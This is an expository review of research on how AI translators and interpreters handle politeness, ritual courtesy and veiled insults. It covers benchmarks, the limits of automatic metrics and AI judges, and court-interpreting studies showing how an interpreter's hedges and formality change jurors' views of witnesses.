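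*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, far larger benchmark of 1,592 questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival: "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." Everyone present knows that the Emperor has scarcely visited Fucha, so the compliment casts doubt on whether he is the father. The Empress understands this, but a less astute consort takes the remark as praise.

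The questions cover what the speaker intends, what a particular listener privately concludes, how every listener reacts, and which of the three categories the line belongs to. The answers come from 47 hours of line-by-line commentary by a specialist in the series. These are the percentage scores of three OpenAI models:

| Model | Speaker's intent | One listener's conclusion | Every listener's reaction | Category |
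|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 50.4 | 39.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the 34 models, at 73.5 per cent. It is now good at recognising when a courteous line is hostile, but noticeably worse at identifying what the hostility is about, which a useful flag would have to explain. The leaderboard has no human score for comparison, and the correct answers are based on one commentator's interpretation, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

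Kang and colleagues also found that adding a definition of mock politeness to the prompt lowered the scores of all three models they tried it on, by 5 to 16 points. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for some of their models, so adding a definition does not reliably help. Adding an excerpt from the commentary raised the score of one model, Gemma-4-31B, from 65.7 to 85.2 per cent, but the commentary largely reveals the answer.

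Recognising insincere courtesy depends heavily on background knowledge. The remark to Fucha reads as an insult only to someone who knows about the Emperor's visits, and a translation app that receives one line of text lacks that information. Some models may also have memorised the series. When the researchers changed the characters' names, Qwen3.8-Max's score on the same questions fell from 67.9 to 58.2 per cent.

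### Understanding a refusal and translating it

One benchmark, *VakyArth*, tests both understanding and translation. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote 578 items for it in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam and gave them to five models. In one item, a Hindi speaker responds to an invitation with *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("Let's see, I'll try"), a standard way to decline. The models predicted that she meant to come. When a multiple-choice question offered a clearly literal reading, the models chose it in 59.1 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 33.3 per cent expected by chance.

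The models' translation scores did not follow their comprehension scores. The Indian model Sarvam-105B correctly answered 78 per cent of the multiple-choice questions on Malayalam speech acts, and Llama 3 8B answered 56 per cent. But Llama's English translations scored 0.61 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and Sarvam's scored 0.38.

Part of the explanation may be that a close translation requires no insight into the speaker's intentions. "Let's see, I'll try" is decent English for the Hindi, and many English speakers would hear the doubt in it. A model that interpreted the woman's reply as a yes could still produce this translation. The misunderstanding would show only if the model added a note, summarised the conversation or changed the line to "I'll do my best to be there". A model that recognised the refusal could still mistranslate it as "I can't come", which loses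 the softness. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) makes the related point that most evaluations test models as listeners, and that good comprehension doesn't guarantee good production.

The taarof and mock politeness scores are therefore most useful for judging how well a model would flag a hidden meaning or adapt the translation to it, because both depend on recognising that meaning. They are a poor guide to how well a model would do if it kept to the wording.

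### Missed rituals and false alarms

A system that misses taarof presents an insincere offer as genuine, as in the taxi example. If a system assumes taarof everywhere, it may tell the CEO that the employee's sincere offer of tea is a formality, and the CEO will politely decline. Missing the insult in mock politeness may lead the recipient to thank the person who insulted them, while treating every compliment as mockery can start a quarrel over sincere congratulations.

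Models also make the second kind of error. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of implied meaning in conversation, found that models sometimes focus on a negative detail and choose a harsher interpretation than people do. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) reports that models given English and Mandarin speech tended to classify sincere remarks as sarcastic when they had a raised pitch and irregular pauses. Altering only those two features raised the rate of this error to as high as 60 per cent.

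How often a custom occurs should affect how readily a system flags it. If 10 of every 1,000 courteous business messages hide an insult, and a system catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the sincere messages, it will raise about 50 false alarms along with the nine correct ones (these figures are invented). Ritual offers are much more common in Iranian conversation than veiled insults are in business letters, so a note about taarof will be right far more often. A mistaken note about taarof also does less damage, because it isn't an accusation.

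### Differences within a culture

Such tests can be criticised for treating a culture as uniform, and the criticism has some merit. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) presents taarof as a three-round ritual that is immediately obvious to any Iranian child. Yet where taarof was called for, native speakers in the study by Gohari Sadr and colleagues departed from the expected reply in nearly one case in five, probably because practice varies among Iranians. Heritage speakers did so in two cases out of five, so a system that assumed taarof from a Persian surname would often be wrong. People also use the ritual for different ends. Mazepova, in *Developing intercultural competence*, quotes the scholar William Beeman's observation that taarof can be manipulative or self-interested.

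Some of the models' replies relied on stereotypes. When a woman offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined on the grounds that men and women in Iran shouldn't share food. The custom of declining at first has nothing to do with gender, and the prompt didn't cast the model as a man. Giving users this explanation in a note would do more harm than giving them no note.

The researchers included situations where taarof doesn't apply, and they warn against oversimplifying the custom. They recommend letting users control cultural adaptation instead of guessing from demographics. *CuBEs* (2026), another culture-specific benchmark, similarly acknowledges that treating a country as a proxy for a culture can hide differences within it. A fairer benchmark would record what proportion of native speakers took each line as ritual and score models on how closely they match it, instead of marking every reply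 against a single answer.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict individuals' answers to a values survey. Demographic profiles improved the predictions of five models, but mostly by moving them toward the typical answers of each person's group. In 81 per cent of cases, GPT-5.1's predictions from a profile were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's real answers were, against about 50 per cent in a comparison using other people's real answers. GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32 per cent when it was given a past conversation instead of a profile, although its predictions also became somewhat less accurate.

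These numbers are about values, so they don't apply directly to politeness, but they do suggest caution about a translation brief that gives the speaker's nationality and little else. It can also help if a flag describes the phrase rather than the speaker. "This phrase is often a courtesy" leaves the passenger free to believe the driver, whereas "Iranians don't mean this" makes a claim about a person the system knows almost nothing about.

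## Conversations through AI interpreters in four languages

An interpreter has to recognise a polite refusal, translate it into a sentence the listener can act on, and then do the same with the reply. In September 2026, Haznitrama and Oh published a test of this using film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Ten systems translated from each language into each of the others, giving 12 directions, none involving English.

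Seven of the systems were general language models from 2026, ranging from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere. The other three were dedicated translation systems: Google Translate and Meta's NLLB-200 and SeamlessM4T.

### A checklist for every line

The researchers took 500 subtitle lines for each pair of languages, favouring lines with features that linguists consider hard to translate, such as Korean honorifics. After they had set up both directions and removed offensive material, they had 5,624 scenarios. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the surrounding dialogue, worked out who was speaking to whom, and wrote a list of yes-or-no questions about the translation. The questions cover three layers:

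- **Facts:** Does the translation keep the statements, names and quantities?
- **Intention and tone:** Does the line still do what the speaker was doing, such as apologising or teasing, and does it sound natural?
- **Social fit:** Do the register, honorifics and face-saving suit this relationship in this culture?

An average checklist has 16.2 questions, of which 2.9 are about facts, 6.2 about intention and tone, and 7.1 about social fit. Once a system had translated the line, a small language model playing the listener replied to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, now acting as judge, then read everything and answered the questions. The score for a scenario is simply

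score = criteria met ÷ all criteria

and a system's pass rate is its average score over all the scenarios.

In one scenario, an Indonesian speaker tells someone called Zhiya that they can't change what has already happened. Google Translate's Korean version conveys that meaning exactly, but it ends in *-seumnida*, a formal ending that suits a news bulletin, and the judge found it too cold for a moment that needed warmth. The translation met 2 of 23 criteria, for a score of 0.09. The same translation scored 0.895 on CometKiwi, a widely used automatic metric.

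The sentence ranked in the top quarter by CometKiwi score but near the bottom by checklist score. The two scores are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The checklist score of 0.09 also doesn't mean that Zhiya would understand only 9 per cent of the message. On an average checklist, a translation with every fact right and everything else wrong would score 2.9 ÷ 16.2, or 0.18, and a single cold verb ending can make a translation fail many of the questions at once.

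### Facts survive better than tone

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 89.8 per cent. Two cheaper models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, had rates of 76.7 and 76.4 per cent. Tiny Aya had the lowest rate among the language models, 44.1 per cent. All the language models except Tiny Aya did significantly better than the dedicated systems.

All ten systems did best on facts, worse on intention and tone, and worst on social fit. The table gives the averages across the ten. The researchers grouped similar questions and weighted each group equally, so these averages don't quite match the overall pass rates.

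| Layer | Into Arabic | Into Korean | Into Indonesian | Into Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 69.9% | 83.2% | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| Intention and tone | 56.8% | 66.8% | 75.1% | 71.7% |
| Social fit | 51.4% | 55.6% | 66.0% | 67.9% |

In Arabic, the systems were especially poor at casual speech. Arabic speakers chat in regional dialects and use Modern Standard Arabic mostly for writing and formal occasions, so a system that defaults to the standard language can make a conversation between friends sound too formal. In Korean, the systems' weak points included verb endings that convey emotion. Bengali was easy to translate into but the hardest language to translate from. Haznitrama and Oh interpret the difficulty with Bengali as a problem of comprehension and the difficulty with Arabic as a problem of adaptation.

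The paper's main finding is that the systems do worse on questions about social fit than on factual ones, but part of that gap comes from how Gemini wrote the questions. Gemini was told to name two or three ways each line could go wrong culturally and to base at least one social-fit question on them. Those questions target likely mistakes, and nothing equivalent made the factual questions harder. The gap therefore doesn't measure exactly how much worse the systems are at manners than at facts, though it does show that a system can pass the factual questions and still fail many of the social-fit ones.

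The researchers also tested five configurations on six-turn conversations. Flash-Lite passed 94.3 per cent of the criteria when it could see the earlier turns and 93.1 per cent when it couldn't, and Qwen3.5 Flash passed 92.3 per cent. NLLB-200 and Tiny Aya passed only 45.0 and 47.2 per cent. Every configuration scored a little lower when the judge assessed each conversation as a whole, including its consistency and whether the speakers reached their goals, than when it assessed each turn.

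Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash scored about 16 points higher in these conversations than on single lines, mostly because the checklists were shorter (5.5 questions per turn) and less demanding. In a small pilot with five conversations per system, the same opening line scored 22 to 24 points higher on the new kind of checklist than on the old one. When the researchers tried more thorough versions of the new checklists on about 125 conversations per system, a gap of about 6 to 9 points remained. They suspect that the later turns were easier to translate.

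### What a fuller brief adds

Haznitrama and Oh also gave the seven language models four different translation briefs for about 1,090 difficult scenarios.

| Brief | All seven models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tiny Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 36.4% | 40.3% | 25.9% |
| Bare instruction plus a description of the situation | 40.3% | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| Specification of purpose, audience, register and so on | 49.0% | 64.1% | 28.1% |
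| Full cultural context | 51.3% | 75.2% | 30.2% |

The bare instruction was stricter than what most users type. It required the models to translate "directly and literally" and not to adapt tone or register, but much of the checklist tests these. Some of the rise from 40.3 to 49.0 per cent therefore comes from removing that restriction.

The specification brief allowed cultural adjustments "where appropriate", but it also asked the models to keep close to the original's length and structure and to match its register as closely as the target language permits. The fullest brief encouraged liberal translation, supplied notes on the two cultures, and told the model to put any necessary explanation in brackets, which in effect flags it for the recipient. This added only another 2.3 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 11 points, but Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash scored lower than they had with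 the specification brief. The same cultural notes had also been used to write the checklists, so the model was given much of the information behind its scoring criteria.

The researchers chose these scenarios for their difficulty, partly by collecting lines that Flash-Lite had already failed. The 51.3 per cent figure is therefore not directly comparable with the overall pass rates, and it does not mean that AI interpreters fail half the time. With the same full brief, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 75.2 per cent of the criteria in these scenarios and 89.8 per cent on the whole set. The selection also makes Flash-Lite look worse than it is in comparisons with other models.

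*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026), a larger study, tested the effect of adding a short instruction about audience and tone to translations from English into more than 50 languages. An AI judge scored how well the results suited their purpose on a scale from 0 to 100, and Google's Gemma-3-27B gained 16.9 points on average. Most of the gain came from describing the situation ("this is a conversation between friends"), not from ordering a particular tone. Haznitrama and Oh's models gained only about four points from such a description, perhaps because they were instructed not to adapt to it.

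Users seldom write briefs, so Merx and colleagues also had models read the surrounding paragraph and draft the briefs themselves. These briefs recovered 71 per cent of the gain in suitability with one model and 80 per cent with another. Giving the model the paragraph along with the sentence, but without a brief, helped little and sometimes made the translation worse.

In their French example, an instruction led the model to add meaning as well as change the tone. The English was "I am glad that you agree". Without the instruction, the model used the formal *vous*. When told that this was a sarcastic message between two women who are friends, it wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, which has the right pronoun and sounds believably sarcastic. But *finalement* adds that the friend eventually came to agree, which the English doesn't say.

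### Why standard metrics miss these failures

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or character sequences a translation shares with a human one, so they penalise good translations that use different words. Newer metrics, such as COMET, are neural networks trained on human quality ratings, and can match different wordings that have similar meanings. CometKiwi, from the same family, compares the translation directly with the source and needs no human translation.

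Another approach imitates a human proofreader. Under the MQM scheme, annotators mark each error and label its type and severity. The usual formula deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*). In metrics such as GEMBA-MQM, a language model does the annotation.

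All these methods can detect a lost number or a reversed meaning in a translation. But social fit depends on facts that the source and translation alone may not reveal, such as whether the speaker is the listener's boss. If the human translation used for comparison is rather formal, as it often was in Merx and colleagues' data, a suitably casual translation also loses marks for differing from it. When they added instructions, the AI judge's scores rose, but the XCOMET metric fell by 0.014 to 0.049 and chrF++ by 3.7 to 11.1 points. The judge and the metrics disagreed most on conversation and social media.

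Manual checks gave similar results. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, found that automatic metrics match human judgement fairly well overall but miss problems of register and tend to overrate literal translations. *BaatCheet* (2026), a collection of dialogues in Indian languages, found that metrics also don't fully capture honorific pronouns.

Haznitrama and Oh used four metrics, including CometKiwi and GEMBA-MQM, to rank the translations produced by their best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the metric, 10.3 to 12.2 per cent of the translations in the top quarter scored 0.6 or less on the checklist. The metrics were worse at identifying failures, since 62.0 to 69.6 per cent of the translations in the bottom quarter scored at least 0.9. A company that threw out the bottom quarter would mostly discard translations that score highly on the checklist, and a warning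 system that relied on such a metric would raise many false alarms.

Metrics can still distinguish a good system from a bad one. Across all ten systems, their correlations with the checklist ranged from 0.30 to 0.53. Within the outputs of either of the two strongest systems, the correlation was close to zero, because these systems rarely make the gross errors that the metrics detect.

The paper describes four of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures in detail. CometKiwi placed each in its top quarter, and two MQM-style metrics found no errors at all:

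- A superior's sarcastic question in Bengali became a polite, apparently sincere one in Korean.
- An Indonesian speaker's invitation to a vulnerable guest used the familiar pronoun in Bengali instead of the respectful one.
- A Korean apology between friends came out in formal Standard Arabic, with masculine grammar for a female speaker.
- A blunt refusal in Bengali stayed blunt in Indonesian.

The first three are clear pragmatic shifts, and in the first the translation was too polite. The fourth is debatable. Its translation met only 9 of 23 criteria, partly because the judge marked it down for not softening the refusal to suit Indonesian manners. If the speaker meant to be blunt, softening the line would change its force. The benchmark tends to reward silent adaptation, so a system that deliberately kept close to the speaker's manner would score lower.

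Cases this extreme are also uncommon. In 131 of 6,000 lines, or 2.2 per cent, the translation scored as excellent on all three metrics but 0.5 or less on the checklist. Someone who can't read the translation doesn't know which lines these are, so the low rate offers them little reassurance.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Using a language model as judge avoids some of these limits, because its input can include a description of the relationship as well as the words. To check their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Haznitrama and Oh recruited 11 native speakers of the four target languages, who agreed with it on 75.4 per cent of the questions. That figure overstates the agreement, since most answers are "yes" and two careless judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40. The native speakers didn't agree with each other much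 more often, at 69 to 77 per cent in the three languages with published figures.

The annotators saw the translation and the checklist but not the original line, because the researchers couldn't find people fluent in both languages for all 12 directions. Between 18 and 43 per cent of the question types require knowledge of the source. For example, an annotator who reads only a smooth Korean translation can't know that the Bengali original was sarcastic.

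This also makes the correction to Gemini's scores hard to interpret. Correcting them with the human answers raised the estimates by 11.8 to 18.8 points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, and by 1.7 points in Arabic. Gemini may have scored the translations too low, or the annotators may have approved translations with faults they couldn't see. The correction was smallest for facts in every language, so if the annotators were right, the drop from facts to social fit is smaller than the headline results suggest.

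Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists and judged the translations, including its own, which scored highest. To check for favouritism, Haznitrama and Oh had Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judge some of the same translations. Gemini scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than Grok did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek did, and the researchers conclude that it didn't favour itself. But it scored Flash-Lite's and Qwen3.5 Flash's translations 10 to 22 points lower than the other judges did. Its lead over those two systems was only 13 points, so the lead might have been smaller or absent with a different judge.

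One innocent explanation is that weaker translations give lenient judges more faults to overlook. DeepSeek certainly tended to say yes. When the researchers reworded questions to reverse the correct answer, its accuracy fell from 96.6 to 38.6 per cent. Gemini lost only 6.1 points on that test, and it detected 81 per cent of the faults the researchers planted in translations. Gemini was a reasonable choice of judge, but the broad ranking of systems is more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

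Other research also finds AI judges weaker on tone than on meaning. Merx and colleagues had one native speaker in each of five languages rate 160 translations. The AI judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.73 to 0.87 for meaning and 0.54 to 0.82 for suitability. The native Khmer speaker gave one translation 100 for meaning but 50 for suitability, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh." In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested five qualities, AI and human scores agreed least on cultural adaptation, though the gap was small.

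Almaghout and colleagues at Apple measured how well human annotators agreed with each other on errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.37 on the location of mistranslations and 0.00 on register errors. Agreement between the humans and the four AI judges tested was no higher than 0.02 for register. The annotators were looking for rare errors in long texts, which is harder than answering a specific question about a single line. Even so, a metric trained on their annotations could learn very little about register.

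People can agree about register when the instructions are clear and the fault is obvious. Almaghout and colleagues also examined translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, about 60 per cent of which were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The human annotators were told to score these zero and consistently did so. The AI judges had the same instruction but gave them high marks because the translations were accurate. The study's strongest judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, are older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models may do better.

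More specific error categories might help with subtler faults. *LQM* (2026), a revised error scheme, has one category for forms of address and honorifics and another for small words such as the Arabic *wallah*, literally an oath by God, which speakers often use just for emphasis. In one of its examples, a model translated *wallah* as "God willing", which made an emphatic statement sound conditional.

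### Subtitles and unequal conditions

Film subtitles are a convenient source of dialogue with clear relationships and strong feelings, but they aren't ordinary conversation. Most of the films were made in languages other than the four studied, so many of the "original" lines were already translations, and their politeness may reflect a subtitler's choices. Some of the subtitles were probably in the models' training data. The formula for choosing difficult lines also poorly predicted which ones the systems would fail.

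The simulated listeners broke character in 6.7 to 12.6 per cent of their Bengali replies, depending on the system, for instance by saying that "my programming forbids" the topic. Leaving out those replies changed the average pass rate by only 0.3 points.

A more serious problem is that the comparison with dedicated systems used unequal inputs. Google Translate, NLLB-200 and SeamlessM4T received only the line itself, while the language models also received the situation and the full cultural brief. A system that isn't told Zhiya needs comforting can produce a suitably warm ending only by chance. The result shows that being able to use a brief is a real advantage, but not how much better the language models would be if every system had the same information. Haznitrama and Oh acknowledge this and didn't run a test with equal inputs.

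### Bilingual raters and marketing emails

In Van Doren and colleagues' benchmark of marketing emails, all 75 raters spoke both English and the target language, so they could read the source. The models received a one-line prompt naming the language and country.

Overall quality averaged 1.68 out of 3, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 2.10. The raters also scored 25 short passages that depend on culture. References to holidays averaged 2.20 and other cultural concepts 2.19, while idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. Scores depended more on the type of passage than on the model. Models also left idioms in English more often than any other type of passage.

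The bilingual raters agreed less about idioms and puns than about holidays, so even raters who see the source can still disagree on matters of taste. Even so, the results support the broader finding that models handle nonliteral wording less well than references they can look up.

### Accurate but unusable

Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, argues that even a better text score would miss much of what makes live interpreting work. He imagines a business meeting in which a speech translation system gets every figure and name right, perhaps scoring higher than a human interpreter on information conveyed. But the system lags two turns behind, can't work out what "this proposal" refers to, and flattens the cues that show whether a decision is tentative or final. The participants interrupt each other, backtrack and eventually switch to English. Fantinuoli calls the impression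 these scores give an "accuracy illusion" and the shortfall in practice a "usability gap".

The meeting is an illustration, and the paper's argument is based on research on human interpreters, not an experiment. But the paper does identify what the four-language benchmark leaves out. Haznitrama and Oh tested text, without delays, intonation or interruptions, so a 94 per cent pass rate over six turns doesn't show that a spoken conversation would go smoothly.

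Fantinuoli takes the professional view that an interpreter should say what the speaker would have said if fluent in the other language. He wants systems to match formality to the setting and explain cultural references. But he also warns against adapting too much in diplomatic or strategic talk, and against softening or sharpening sensitive language unless the context requires it. When the stakes are high, he favours the least invasive choice, so it might well be right to leave the Bengali refusal blunt.

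Fantinuoli also thinks AI interpreters should ask the speaker to repeat a sentence when the translation is uncertain, as a human interpreter would. At present, systems usually output the most probable translation, and the listener can't tell when it is a guess.

However, one of his suggestions would cause a new problem. His proof-of-concept instruction tells a language model to paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words, if its confidence in the speech recognition or translation falls below a threshold. The listener will assume that the hedge came from the speaker. If a noisy microphone lowered the model's confidence, a supplier who clearly promised 40,000 units would seem to be promising only roughly that many. If the system instead displayed a separate notice that it might have misheard the number, the buyer could ask again without doubting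 the supplier.

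## How an interpreter's politeness changed mock jurors' view of witnesses

Listeners who mistake an interpreter's hedge for the speaker's own may think less of the speaker. Researchers have studied this problem with human interpreters in courtrooms for decades. Jurors must decide whether to believe a witness, and when the witness speaks another language, most of them can judge only the interpreter's words.

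The research began with witnesses who needed no interpreter. Tang (2023), in *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions*, a master's thesis from Taiwan, describes studies by William O'Barr and colleagues at Duke University in the 1970s. They noticed that witnesses of low social status often spoke in a style the researchers called "powerless", full of hedges ("kinda", "I guess"), hesitations, intensifiers and polite forms. They then played people two recordings of the same testimony, one with these features and one without. Most listeners found the witness more competent, intelligent and trustworthy in the version without them.

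Berk-Seligson's *The Bilingual Courtroom*, first published in 1990, extended the question to interpreted testimony. She observed American courts for seven months and drew on 114 hours of recordings of Spanish-English proceedings. Interpreters made lawyers' questions harsher or gentler and witnesses' answers more or less cooperative, mostly without realising it. Most considered vocabulary their main linguistic problem.

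She then tested some of the changes she had heard in court. Mock jurors, people playing jurors in an experiment, listened to a witness testify in Spanish through an interpreter. The Spanish was the same in every version, but the English differed in politeness, formality, hedging or grammatical voice. The mock jurors rated the witness for convincingness, competence, intelligence and trustworthiness. Linguists call this a matched-guise design. If the groups that heard each version are otherwise alike, any difference in the ratings comes from the interpreter's wording.

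### One change at a time

An interpreter may translate a witness's plain "no" as "No, sir." Mock jurors thought better of witnesses whose English answers included forms like "sir" and "ma'am". Berk-Seligson (2002), in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, concludes that an interpreter can change jurors' impression of a witness by changing how polite the testimony is.

Mock jurors also rated the witness higher on all four qualities when the interpreter raised the register to very formal English. Hedging lowered their ratings, so an interpreter who says "well" or "I think" while searching for a word can make a confident witness seem unsure.

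Listeners also generally found witnesses less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive, according to the Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures*, which relies on a 1996 legal article's account of the findings. The passive can hide who did something. For example, "The window was broken" leaves out the confession in "I broke the window". Listeners may have disliked the style, or they may have thought the witness was dodging the question.

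These results differ in part from O'Barr's. His team counted polite forms as part of the powerless style, but "sir" helped Berk-Seligson's witness. Overly correct grammar hurt witnesses who testified in English, whereas very formal interpreting helped. Perhaps jurors find bookish English pretentious in a witness but normal in an interpreter. Whatever the reason, research on native speakers is an unreliable guide to which changes will help someone who speaks through an interpreter.

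### From ratings to verdicts

Sandra Hale, who researches court interpreting in Australia, has argued that an interpreter's competence can make the difference between conviction and acquittal (*New research reveals the importance of accurate court interpreting*, 2010). Jurors' ratings of a witness can't establish that on their own, since a juror may trust the witness and still find the other evidence stronger.

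In *Well…ah…*, Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000) asked Hispanic mock jurors for verdicts. A prosecution witness testified either in English or in Spanish through an English interpreter, with or without hedges and hesitations. When the witness spoke Spanish, jurors convicted the defendant 47 per cent of the time if the testimony had no hedges and hesitations, and 34 per cent of the time if it did. The language of the testimony made no difference to the verdicts overall.

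The experiment varied the witness's own style, so it did not test what happens when an interpreter changes that style. The effect of hesitation also depended on the juror's dominant language. Jurors who know Spanish can hear the witness hesitate, so it is hard to say how much of the 13-point gap came through the interpreter's English. Under California's standard instruction, quoted by The Jury Expert, an online magazine for trial lawyers, jurors must rely solely on the interpreter's version even if they understand the witness. They may find this hard to do after hearing the witness pause for several seconds before naming the defendant.

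To test the effect of the interpreter's changes directly, Tang adapted a mock trial about a fatal drunk-driving crash so that the defendant spoke Vietnamese, and recorded his testimony with two Mandarin interpretations. The Vietnamese included hedges and hesitations in both recordings, but only one interpretation had any (16 hedges and 14 hesitations). Tang randomly assigned 60 people eligible to serve as citizen judges, Taiwan's equivalent of jurors, to hear one of the recordings. They rated the defendant on a scale from 1 to 5 and suggested a sentence.

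| | Hedges kept | Hedges removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.30 | 3.57 |
| Convincingness | 3.47 | 3.73 |
| Intelligence | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Average fixed sentence | 8.38 years | 8.19 years |
| Life sentences | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The abstract presents the lower trust ratings and longer sentences as findings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The results are also weak evidence that hedges don't matter, because a study with 30 people in each group will usually miss differences this small. The case itself depended little on credibility, since the defendant admitted hitting the victim after drinking, and all 60 participants found him guilty.

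Two Japanese experiments by Mizuno, summarised by Tang, tested something closer to what an AI translator might do. In one, the interpreter used either neutral words or words with incriminating connotations, and most of the mock lay judges thought the defendant seemed guiltier when they heard the incriminating words. In the other, the interpreter either adapted the defendant's words to Japanese culture so that they expressed remorse or left them unadapted. Listeners were more inclined to believe that the defendant had shown remorse when they heard the adapted version. Lay judges in Japan help to set the sentence, so an interpreter who adapts a defendant's words without saying so could affect how long the defendant spends in prison.

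### Why a kinder version isn't neutral

An interpreter who adds "sir" may only be trying to be courteous, and the witness would probably not object. But jurors treat a witness's manner as evidence, so the change can harm the other side's case. If a prosecution witness is unsure whom they saw and the interpreter makes them sound certain, jurors have less reason to doubt the identification. If the interpreter makes a defendant sound more honest, the prosecution has to argue against an impression the defendant didn't create. The same problem arises whenever an official has to decide whether to believe someone, as in an asylum interview.

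An office email is different, because a supervisor who reads a more courteous request for two extra days is mainly deciding whether to grant it. Even so, the admission of carelessness that GPT-4.5 invented in its translation could have affected what the supervisor thought of the employee.

Interpreters also change what the witness hears. Hale studied 17 local court hearings in New South Wales, according to Angermeyer's 2005 review (*Book Review*) of her 2004 book *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*. In cross-examination, lawyers often make a statement and expect the witness to confirm it ("I put it to you that..."). Interpreters sometimes turned these statements into ordinary questions, which Hale argues made the cross-examination less coercive. They also left out "well", "now" and "you see" almost every time. A witness who hears a polite question may not realise that the lawyer is accusing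 them of lying, and their relaxed answer may look odd to the jurors, who heard the accusation.

Listeners cannot easily notice any of this. In Tang's interviews, 43 of the 60 participants rated the interpreter's performance as positive, 17 as neutral and none as negative. People who heard the version without hedges often praised the interpreter for being neutral and unemotional, while those who heard the hedges often praised her for conveying the defendant's tone faithfully. The version that removed 30 features of the defendant's speech received 23 positive ratings, compared with 20 for the version that kept them.

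Some listeners couldn't tell whether the defendant or the interpreter was uncertain. One noticed that "possibly" came up often in the Mandarin and assumed that the defendant had said it, but wondered whether the interpreter doubted her own work. An AI system that followed Fantinuoli's suggestion to hedge when a translation is uncertain would risk causing the same confusion.

Checking the original afterwards can be difficult too. In Taiwan, the court transcript records the interpreter's version, not the foreign-language testimony. Tang describes a 2022 case in which somebody asked a Taipei court for the recording of a hearing to check the interpreting. The court refused because the applicant had not identified any omissions in the transcript, which would have been very hard to do without hearing the recording.

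### Hale's case for keeping the manner

Hale's remedy is for the interpreter to reproduce how the witness speaks as well as what the witness says. She considers an interpretation accurate if listeners can perceive the message and its author much as listeners to the original would, which she says requires "faithfulness of content and manner of speech". Ideally, the interpreter should perform like an actor, taking on each speaker's style, register and even grammatical errors.

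Her experiments give this some support. Bilingual listeners gave significantly different ratings to witnesses' original Spanish and the interpreters' English versions. English-speaking law students also rated interpretations of the same testimony differently when only the style changed. But when the English kept the powerless features of the Spanish, the original and the interpretation received similar ratings. So, at least between these two languages, a version that keeps the hesitations can leave much the same impression as the original. Some courts require this. San Mateo County Superior Court in California, for example, tells interpreters to include pauses and hedges.

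Angermeyer objects that the impression may itself be unfair. People tend to judge hesitant or nonstandard speakers as less intelligent and less credible, whether or not they are. In his view, an interpreter who acts out the witness's style reinforces this prejudice and may add some of their own. He points out that Hale herself classed some features of nonstandard varieties of Spanish as errors. An interpreter who turned these features into bad English grammar would attribute mistakes to the witness that the witness never made.

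This is a good argument against imitating accents and grammatical errors. It is a weaker argument for removing hesitation, because an interpreter who corrects for jurors' prejudice has to guess how prejudiced they are, and the other side can't question a correction it doesn't know about. A judge can at least openly warn jurors not to judge people by their fluency.

Copying the form of the original can also fail by Hale's own definition. An article from NAJIT (2016), the American association of court interpreters and translators, gives the example of a judge who asks, "Do you understand your rights?" In English, the judge's tone and bearing may make the question polite, whereas an Arabic speaker would express that politeness in words. An interpreter who adds nothing may therefore make a courteous judge sound brusque, but adding a polite phrase seems to break the rule against additions. The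 addition could still be right under Hale's definition, because the aim is to leave the listener with the same impression.

Tang also cites a 2011 study by Lee, which compared interpreters and translators working on testimony from real court proceedings. The interpreters generally lost the witnesses' repetitions, false starts, hesitations and slang. The translators, who had more time, kept more of the style. But their attempts to reproduce incoherent passages were sometimes more awkward than the originals, which could make a nervous witness seem confused.

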